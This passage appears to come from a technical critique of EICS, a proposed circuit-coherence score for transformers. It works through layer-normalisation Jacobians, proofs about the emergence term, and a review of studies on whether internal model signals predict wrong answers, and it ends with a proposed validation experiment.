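Here y is the normalised result, σ is the standard deviation, H is the number of values and 1 is a column of ones. If we multiply J by the stream x, the last term subtracts the mean of x and the middle term subtracts the rest, so the product is again zero.

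The steps after the normalisation in a head or MLP block only multiply this zero by more derivatives. The linearised contributions of all the components that write to the stream, plus the original embedding, therefore sum to zero at every head and MLP block in GPT-2, and the disagreement at each one is its entire activation. For the full graph, the repaired S would be close to 1 on every prompt and therefore uninformative.

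In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proved the same result for a method that explains a prediction by multiplying each input by its gradient. In practice, layer normalisation adds a small number ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, so a fraction ε / (ε + variance) of the sum remains. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, that is 0.001%. Ali and colleagues found that attention also distorts the sum, because the attention weights depend on the inputs. They address both problems by treating the attention weights and the normalisation factor as constants when computing gradients, which requires little extra code and usually makes the gradients faster to compute.

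Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, extended this to whole models by also freezing the nonlinear part of the activation functions. For models such as Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, the resulting Jacobian multiplied by the input embeddings reproduced the output with a relative error of about one in a million, while the ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce it. Golden's method relies on linear layers without added constants. GPT-2's layers have these constants, so they would still show up as disagreement.

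#### What freezing hides

Holding the divisor fixed makes the contributions add up, but they no longer give the effect of removing a component. In the example, removing (3, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4), which normalises to (0, 1). The component's true effect is therefore (0.6, 0.8) − (0, 1) = (0.6, −0.2), while holding the divisor at 5 gives (0.6, 0).

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error in GPT-2 small. They estimated each head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token with the divisor frozen, then compared this estimate with the actual change in the logit when they subtracted the head's output. Over 1,000 passages, the average error was 49% of the average true effect.

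Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 small to work without layer normalisation, which reduced the error to zero. This increased prediction loss by 0.04 to 0.09 nats per token, depending on the dataset. Such a model would suit EICS better, although they warn that its internals are similar but not identical to the original's. Removing normalisation didn't significantly improve the accuracy of gradient estimates of patching effects, so other nonlinearities must cause much of their error.

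A frozen Jacobian is also unsuitable for EI, the other half of EICS. EI measures how a component responds to random changes in its input, but Golden notes that a frozen Jacobian is accurate only at the exact input where it was computed. A repaired EICS would need frozen Jacobians for S and ordinary ones for E.

### The emergence term when α is 1 or more

The emergence term E is positive only if the EI of the whole circuit exceeds the sum of its components' EI. Suppose α, the ratio of input variance to noise variance, is 1. Two components in a chain have gains of 0.8 and 0.9, so the whole chain has a gain of 0.72.

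EI(whole) = ½ log(1 + 0.72²) = 0.209 nats

Sum over components = ½ log(1 + 0.8²) + ½ log(1 + 0.9²) = 0.247 + 0.297 = 0.544 nats

The sum is larger, so E is 0. No choice of gains would change this. For gains g and h, the sum over components contains the product

(1 + αg²)(1 + αh²) = 1 + αg² + αh² + α²g²h²

while the whole chain has only 1 + αg²h². When α is at least 1, α² is at least α, so the product is never smaller.

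The result holds for every circuit without loops, which includes every circuit in a single forward pass. The proof assumes that the circuit's output is one of its components and that each component counts each of its inputs once.

1. For every component v, let M(v) be the matrix that turns a small change in the circuit's input into the resulting change in v. Stack these matrices for everything v reads and call the stack P. (If v reads the circuit's input directly, P also includes an identity matrix.) Then M(v) = J(v) · P.
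2. Start with G = I, the identity matrix. Go through the components from input to output, and at each one add α · M(v)ᵀM(v) to G.
3. By a standard rule for determinants, each addition multiplies det G by det(I + α · J P G⁻¹ Pᵀ Jᵀ), where J is short for J(v).
4. Before we add v, G already contains I and the term α · MᵀM for every component that v reads. If α is at least 1, then G is at least as large as PᵀP, in the sense that G − PᵀP has no negative eigenvalues. It follows that P G⁻¹ Pᵀ is at most I, and that the factor in step 3 is at most det(I + αJJᵀ).
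5. Half the logarithm of det(I + αJJᵀ) is the EI of v. At the end, ½ log det G is therefore at most the sum of the components' EI.
6. The final G includes the output component's own term, so ½ log det G is at least the EI of the whole circuit.

The whole therefore never exceeds the sum of its parts, and EICS is 0 on every prompt when α is at least 1. Treating each edge as a separate part would make the sum larger, so EICS would still be 0.

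### Positive scores below α = 1

For a chain of two components, rearranging the inequality shows exactly when E is positive:

α + 1/g² + 1/h² < 1

For the chain in the previous section, with gains of 4 and 2 and an α of 0.125, the left side is 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.25 ≈ 0.44, so E is positive. If either gain is 1 or less, E is 0 for every α, so a chain can have a positive E only if it amplifies the signal at both steps. But a name mover, which simply copies a name to the end of the sentence, need not amplify anything.

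E also depends on the scale at which the model stores activations, because EI does. With two gains of 2 and an α of 0.1, E is 0.30. Storing the first component's output at ten times the size changes the gains to 20 and 0.2, and E falls to 0. Dividing by N cancels only the unit of information, although Krasnovsky describes the score as dimensionless.

The positive scores have a further problem. The formula for EI assumes that a component adds noise to its output. EICS makes that assumption for every component separately, but for the whole circuit it adds noise only once, at the end. If we let the first component's noise pass through the second in the chain with gains of 4 and 2, and set the variance of each noise to 1, then

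signal variance = 0.125 · 8² = 8

noise variance = 2² + 1 = 5

EI(whole) = ½ log(1 + 8/5) = 0.48 nats

The first component alone has an EI of 0.55 nats, so the EI of the whole circuit no longer exceeds the sum of its components' EIs, and the score drops from 0.24 to 0.

The same thing happens in any loop-free circuit and for any α. Given the noisy outputs that a component reads from others, its own output can add information about the circuit's input only if it also reads that input directly, and it then adds at most its own EI. The whole circuit therefore cannot carry more information about its input than the sum of its components' EIs. Under this reading of the definition, every positive E comes from leaving out noise that the components' own EI includes.

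### The fast mode can reverse the result

The fast mode avoids computing determinants. One way to do that is the shortcut from the previous section, which replaces each EI by half of α times the sum of squared gains. For two components with gains of 2 and an α of 1, the two modes disagree about whether there is any emergence:

| | Exact | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| EI of the whole chain, gain 4 | 1.42 | 8 |
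| EI of each component, gain 2 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Whole minus sum | −0.19 | 4 |
| E | 0 | 0.5 |

The shortcut omits the logarithm that limits the effect of large gains. It overestimates EI by a factor of 2.5 for each component and 5.6 for the whole chain, which creates a positive difference.

With the shortcut, α also cancels out of E, which for a two-component chain becomes 1 − 1/g² − 1/h² (or 0 if that is negative). A researcher who varied α to check the robustness of a fast-mode score would therefore see no change and might wrongly conclude that the score is robust. The exact mode approaches the same value as α goes to zero, but the shortcut is reliable only when α times the squared gain is much smaller than 1, both for each component and for the whole circuit. With gains of 2, even an α of 0.1 is too large, because the exact E is 0.30 while the shortcut still gives 0.5.

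### The toy simulation

Krasnovsky's paper simulates a toy example as a sanity check. The simulation produces positive scores, but its script treats two paths through the circuit as the parts, rather than the individual components.

Suppose both paths have a gain of g and their effects add up in the same direction. The whole circuit then has a gain of 2g, and E is positive if

1 + 4αg² > (1 + αg²)²

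which simplifies to αg² < 2. The table assumes an α of 1.

| Gain of each path | EI of the whole | Sum over paths | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 1.15 | 1.18 | 0 |

This doesn't contradict the proof, because the step that adds the two paths isn't one of the parts. At a gain of 1, counting that step as a part would raise the sum over paths from 0.69 to 1.24 nats and reduce E to 0.

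Oddly, making both paths stronger lowers the score, and two paths that carry identical signals count as emergent if they are weak enough. The noise is again the cause, because two aligned signals add up to twice the size of one, while the formula for the whole circuit assumes no more noise than there is on one path. If the noise from both paths reached the output, the whole circuit would have an EI of ½ log(1 + 2αg²), which is never more than the sum of the two paths' EIs.

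The script also computes the inconsistency from wiring that doesn't match its Jacobian for the whole circuit. E and S therefore describe two different circuits, so the simulation can't show that dividing one by 1 plus the other gives a sensible score.

### A small spectral gap without inconsistency

The spectral gap limits how far a circuit's activations can be from a set of values that agree on every edge. Krasnovsky remarks that inconsistency and the gap are linked, so that a consistent circuit would not have a tiny gap. A long chain is a counterexample. Let 100 components each copy the value 1 from the one before. Every edge predicts 1 and finds 1, so S is exactly 0. The spectral gap of a chain of n such components is

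λ = 2 − 2 cos(π/n)

which is 0.001 for n = 100.

A large gap doesn't guarantee consistency either. In a chain of three components where B = A − 2 and C = B + 2, all slopes are 1 and λ is 1. If A is 1, then B is −1 and C is 1. The edges predict 1 for B and −1 for C, so both predictions are off by 2, and S is √8 / √3 ≈ 1.63.

Neither quantity determines the other because the gap depends only on the Jacobians, while S also depends on the activations and on constants.

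### Repairs and what they cost

The repair to S that needs the least computation combines the two changes above by adding up each component's incoming edges and freezing the normalisation factors. The repaired score takes about as much computation as before, but it no longer assigns the disagreement to individual edges.

Freezing attention weights as well would remove more of the nonlinearity, but S would then miss the step that selects the right name in the IOI example. The S-inhibition heads affect the answer by changing where the name movers attend, and freezing attention sets that influence to zero. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their graphs, which show what information moves between positions but not why the model moved it.

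With every nonlinearity frozen and the constants included, the full model has an S of 0 on every prompt. For a smaller circuit, S then measures only how much of each component's input comes from outside the circuit, which shows missing parts rather than coherence. In their attribution graphs, Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of 10 while losing 20% of the behaviour explained. S, repaired this way, could show which of the remaining nodes lost the most input.

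Another option is to compare changes between a clean and a corrupted prompt:

disagreement(v) = Σ J(u → v) · (a′(u) − a(u)) − (a′(v) − a(v))

Here a′ is the activation on the corrupted prompt. Constants cancel, so S for the chain with B = 4A − 3 and C = 2B + 4 falls from 0.33 to 0. Layer normalisation also causes a smaller error. If the stream changes from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the ordinary Jacobian predicts a change of (0.224, −0.168) in the normalised result, and the true change is (0.2, −0.2). The error is 14% of the true change, compared with 100% for the original calculation, and nothing needs to be frozen.

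This version needs a corrupted prompt and a second forward pass, which the original EICS does not need. It also takes one Jacobian product per component. The result would measure how well a linear approximation fits the change between the two prompts, which helps a researcher decide whether EAP scores are safe to use on that pair.

The emergence term is harder to fix. One could replace the subtraction with a ratio, EI(whole) / Σ EI(component), which lies between 0 and 1 when α is at least 1, so it needs no clipping. For the chain with gains of 0.8 and 0.9, the ratio is 0.209 / 0.544 = 0.38. But for a chain of n perfect copies it is 1/n, which falls as the chain gets longer, so the ratio makes sense only for comparing prompts on the same circuit. It also still depends on α and on the units of the activations. Dividing every activation by its standard deviation over a dataset would remove the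 dependence on units, but would require a dataset.

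## Whether internal consistency predicts a correct answer

Despite its defects, EICS could be useful if, as Krasnovsky hypothesises, a circuit is more coherent when the model answers correctly than when it makes something up. Only experiments on language models can test this.

### The proposed validation

Krasnovsky outlines a test on factual questions. The researcher first uses attribution graphs to find a circuit that retrieves facts, then computes EICS on two sets of prompts. Set A contains questions with verifiable answers, and set B contains adversarial prompts or prompts that tend to make models invent answers. The hypothesis predicts higher scores on set A. The plan also includes seven comparisons:

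| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | How strongly the model favours its answer |
| Ensemble variance | How much several separately trained models disagree |
| Conformal set size | How many candidate answers a method must keep to include the right one, say, 90% of the time |
| Edge activation correlation | How similar the activations at the two ends of an edge are |
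| Edge alignment residual | How badly a fitted linear map predicts the receiving activation |
| Inconsistency only | 1 / (1 + S), without the emergence term |
| Emergence only | E, without the inconsistency |

The last two are ablations of the score, which show whether either half does all the work.

Nobody appears to have published the results of such a test. Parekh cites the proposal, and Grant and Wang count it among the closest concurrent work on transformers, but both papers address other questions.

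The plan needs some changes before anyone runs it. Krasnovsky suggests α = 1 as one possible setting, but if the parts are the circuit's components, this makes the exact score 0 on every prompt. The edge alignment residual also has to be computed over many prompts, because some linear map always fits a single prompt perfectly.

A bigger problem is that sets A and B differ in more than whether the model is right. Suppose each set has 100 prompts, and the model answers 90 correctly in set A and 30 in set B. A detector that responds only to adversarial wording gives every prompt in A the same high score and every prompt in B the same low one. Its AUROC, the probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one (counting ties as half), is 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The detector looks good even though its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones within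 either set.

### Agreement between layers

The closest evidence comes mostly from methods that score a whole model. In *Between the Layers Lies the Truth*, Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026) measure how much a model's layers agree during one forward pass. They convert each layer's activation into a probability distribution and compute the KL divergence between every ordered pair of layers, so a 32-layer model gives a table of 1,024 numbers. They then use labelled answers to train a classifier that predicts from this table whether an answer is correct.

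Badash and colleagues compared this with a probe trained on the raw activations. Their main measure was AUPRC, which also scores how well a method ranks answers but suits data where one outcome is rare. The table gives their method's lead over the probe in percentage points.

| Model | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.80 | +2.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | −1.37 | +0.95 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.72 | +1.35 |

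The layer comparison was therefore slightly worse on familiar data and slightly better on new data. Badash and colleagues also report gains of up to 21 points in the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of predicted probabilities, but these are hard to interpret. They define the score as 1 minus the mean squared error, so always predicting 50% would score 0.75. In their test on a compressed version of Qwen3-14B, every value for both methods is below 0.65. Either both methods did worse than always predicting 50%, or the table lists the error itself, in which case lower is better and the probe did better on average (0.317 versus 0.370).

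These results support only the looser claim that internal signals help to predict errors. The layers reflect everything the model is doing, not just one circuit, and the classifier can learn any pattern, even one where disagreement accompanies right answers. The main comparison also leaves out token probability, which Badash and colleagues consider brittle. *LayerLens*, a technical report, includes that comparison and shows a modest gain, though again from the whole model. Over 32,453 tokens, a score based on how a token's rank changes from layer to layer had an AUROC of 0.815, against 0.778 for the output probability.

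*Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency* (Kim, Lamb and colleagues, 2025) reports that usable information is missing between layers when a model hallucinates. The paper studies ambiguous prompts and unanswerable questions. These resemble Krasnovsky's set B and raise the same problem, because recognising an unanswerable question is different from recognising a wrong answer to an ordinary one.

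One earlier method, BLOOD, uses nearly the same quantities as EICS. Badash and colleagues describe it as measuring the squared size of the Jacobians between layers, which tends to be smaller on inputs that resemble the training data. If Jacobians inside a circuit also shrink on familiar questions, the emergence term could fall on the questions that the model is most likely to answer correctly, which would make EICS a worse predictor of correct answers. For example, in a chain of two components, lowering both gains from 3 to 2 lowers the fast-mode E from 0.78 to 0.50.

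### Consistency between paraphrases

In their sheaf-based work on paraphrases, Grant and Wang rank the coordinates of the residual stream by how much they differ between two versions of a sentence, set the most variable ones to zero and measure the change in the model's output. Across nine models, this change was 5.6 to 26.5 times as large as for control coordinates. (In an earlier version, Grant and Wang reported 3.5 to 26.5 times for five models.)

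The controls were the remaining coordinates closest in variability to the tested ones, but as a group they had only 13–53% as much variability. Removing the tested coordinates therefore removes more variation, which accounts for part of the ratio.

The experiment measures influence on the output, not whether the answer is correct, so it doesn't support the hypothesis about circuits. It also shows that internal disagreement isn't necessarily a fault. When Grant and Wang removed the directions that varied most between paraphrases, the models recalled only 0–5% of facts, while removing random directions from the 7-billion-parameter models did no such damage. (EICS measures disagreement along edges on one prompt, so this doesn't refute it either.)

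Another of Grant and Wang's measures, harmonic mass, is closer to coherence. Two routes lead from a sentence at one layer to its paraphrase at the next, depending on whether the wording or the layer changes first. Harmonic mass is roughly the share of the measured differences that cannot be reconciled between the two routes. Among six models, those with more harmonic mass generally preserved fewer facts when Grant and Wang pushed the models' activations in a random direction, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

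That figure is for two layers. The same calculation gives 0.77 for four or eight layers and 0.60 for 16 layers, where five models have a value. The measure also compares models with each other, so it can't show which answers a given model gets wrong.

### Whether confidence and answers share a circuit

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether the parts of a model that produce an answer also produce its confidence in that answer. They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a probe on the model's last layer to predict the share that were correct. They then intervened on the model and checked whether the answer and the probe's confidence changed together.

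One test set the embeddings of the question's subject to zero and then restored clean activations one location at a time. Suppose this corruption lowers the right answer's probability from 0.8 to 0.2 and the probe's confidence from 0.7 to 0.3. If restoring one activation brings the probability halfway back, to 0.5, a shared circuit should also bring the confidence halfway back, to 0.5. On questions from one dataset, this proportional rule explained more than 60% of the variance in most cases.

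In another test, Teplica and colleagues ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time. The changes in the two quantities matched better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. But the median share of variance explained was only 33%, while they had predicted more than half.

Some overlap is unavoidable because the probe reads the model's last layer, which damage to any earlier layer can affect. A second probe for an unrelated property, such as the question's topic, would show how much of the overlap is specific to confidence. The study supports the idea that confidence depends on the process that finds the answer, but it doesn't test whether that process is more coherent when the answer is right.

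The first test also excluded questions where the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.05 or less, which removed the confident errors that EICS would be most useful for detecting. In one excluded case, the model was confidently wrong about which instrument Terence Blanchard plays. Teplica and colleagues suggest that in such cases the probe may follow the path that leads to the wrong answer. If a model retrieves a false fact by the same steps as a true one, its circuit could be just as coherent, in which case EICS would not detect the error.

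Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, looked within layers, using features from sparse autoencoders. On multiple-choice questions, they found features that were more active when the model was confidently wrong than when it was confidently right. They suppressed 137 of these in Llama-3.1-8B, one at a time, and 68% had almost no effect on accuracy. A signal can therefore accompany errors without causing them. (The category itself is unstable, since only 7.5% of these features stayed in it under a looser definition of confidence.)

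Three features associated with both uncertainty and error predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.79, which again supports the looser claim about internal signals. The separate features that Patel and colleagues found don't contradict the shared locations that *SCIURus* reports, because one layer can contain many features.

### Evidence from attribution graphs

Two studies of attribution graphs are more relevant to the hypothesis. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) reports that correct answers tend to have deeper, better integrated and more coherent graphs, while wrong answers have fragmented ones. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trains a classifier on features of attribution graphs to predict whether a reasoning step is correct.

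The first result most directly supports a link between coherence and correctness. But each prompt has its own graph, so a fragmented graph may mean that the model used different components, while EICS is meant to test whether a fixed circuit is working well. Both studies also train classifiers on graph structure, whereas EICS is a fixed formula that compares activations.

### A decisive experiment

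A good test would ask whether EICS separates right answers from wrong ones when the circuit, the kind of question and the model's confidence are the same:

1. Find one fact-retrieval circuit on a separate set of questions. Check that it reproduces the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones, since otherwise a low score may only mean that another circuit was active.
2. Choose α (below 1), N and the version of EICS before looking at any test scores.
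3. Pair each wrong answer with a right one to a question of the same form, such as two questions about the capitals of countries. The model should have given both answers about the same probability.
4. Use answers of one token. *U-Space* (2026) notes that answer length can be strongly associated with both uncertainty scores and correctness.
5. Count how often the right answer in a pair has the higher EICS. Chance is 50%.
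6. Repeat the count with at least 99 random subgraphs. They should have the same number of edges as the circuit and similar numbers of inputs per component, because S grows with the number of inputs.

If EICS picks the right answer in 55% of pairs, the researcher needs about 780 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level.

Matching on probability prevents EICS from succeeding just by repeating information already in the output. A second analysis should use unmatched questions, because a practical score has to improve on token probability there. How hard this is depends on the dataset. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC for output entropy of 0.80 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, but only 0.48 on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. A nearly useless score could therefore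 beat entropy on MMLU, so TriviaQA is the better test.

For the unmatched questions, the researcher fits one model that predicts correctness from token probability and entropy, and another that also uses EICS. The researcher then tests both on held-out questions, including a type that neither was fitted on. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it rates as 80% likely to be right will be right. Its Brier error should also be lower than that of a constant prediction. If 62% of answers are right, always predicting 62% gives an error of 0.24.

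The conformal comparison can also use internal signals. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) measures how much more predictable the question makes a model's response at each layer, and uses the total across layers as a conformal score. A researcher could replace this score with EICS and check whether the sets of candidate answers become smaller while still containing the correct answer equally often.

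A pilot on IOI would take less work because the circuit is already known. GPT-2 small makes errors on 23% of passages that repeat the right name, so about 3,400 passages would yield 780 errors to pair. In these errors the model picks the wrong name rather than inventing a fact, but a coherence score that can't detect them would be a poor candidate for harder cases.

| Result on held-out questions | What it would mean |
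|---|---|
| EICS is at chance within matched pairs | No support for the hypothesis on this circuit |
| EICS beats chance, but random subgraphs do as well | A general internal signal predicts errors |
| EICS beats chance and the random subgraphs, but adds nothing to token probability on unmatched questions | The hypothesis has support, but the score has little practical use |
| EICS also improves predictions on unmatched questions | The hypothesis has support and the score is useful |

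Even the last result would be a correlation. To test whether incoherence causes errors, a researcher could copy activations from a question the model answered correctly into its run on one it answered incorrectly. The researcher would replace only the edges with the largest disagreement, leaving out any that already carry the answer. If incoherence caused the errors, the model should then answer the second question correctly more often than after equally large changes to other edges.
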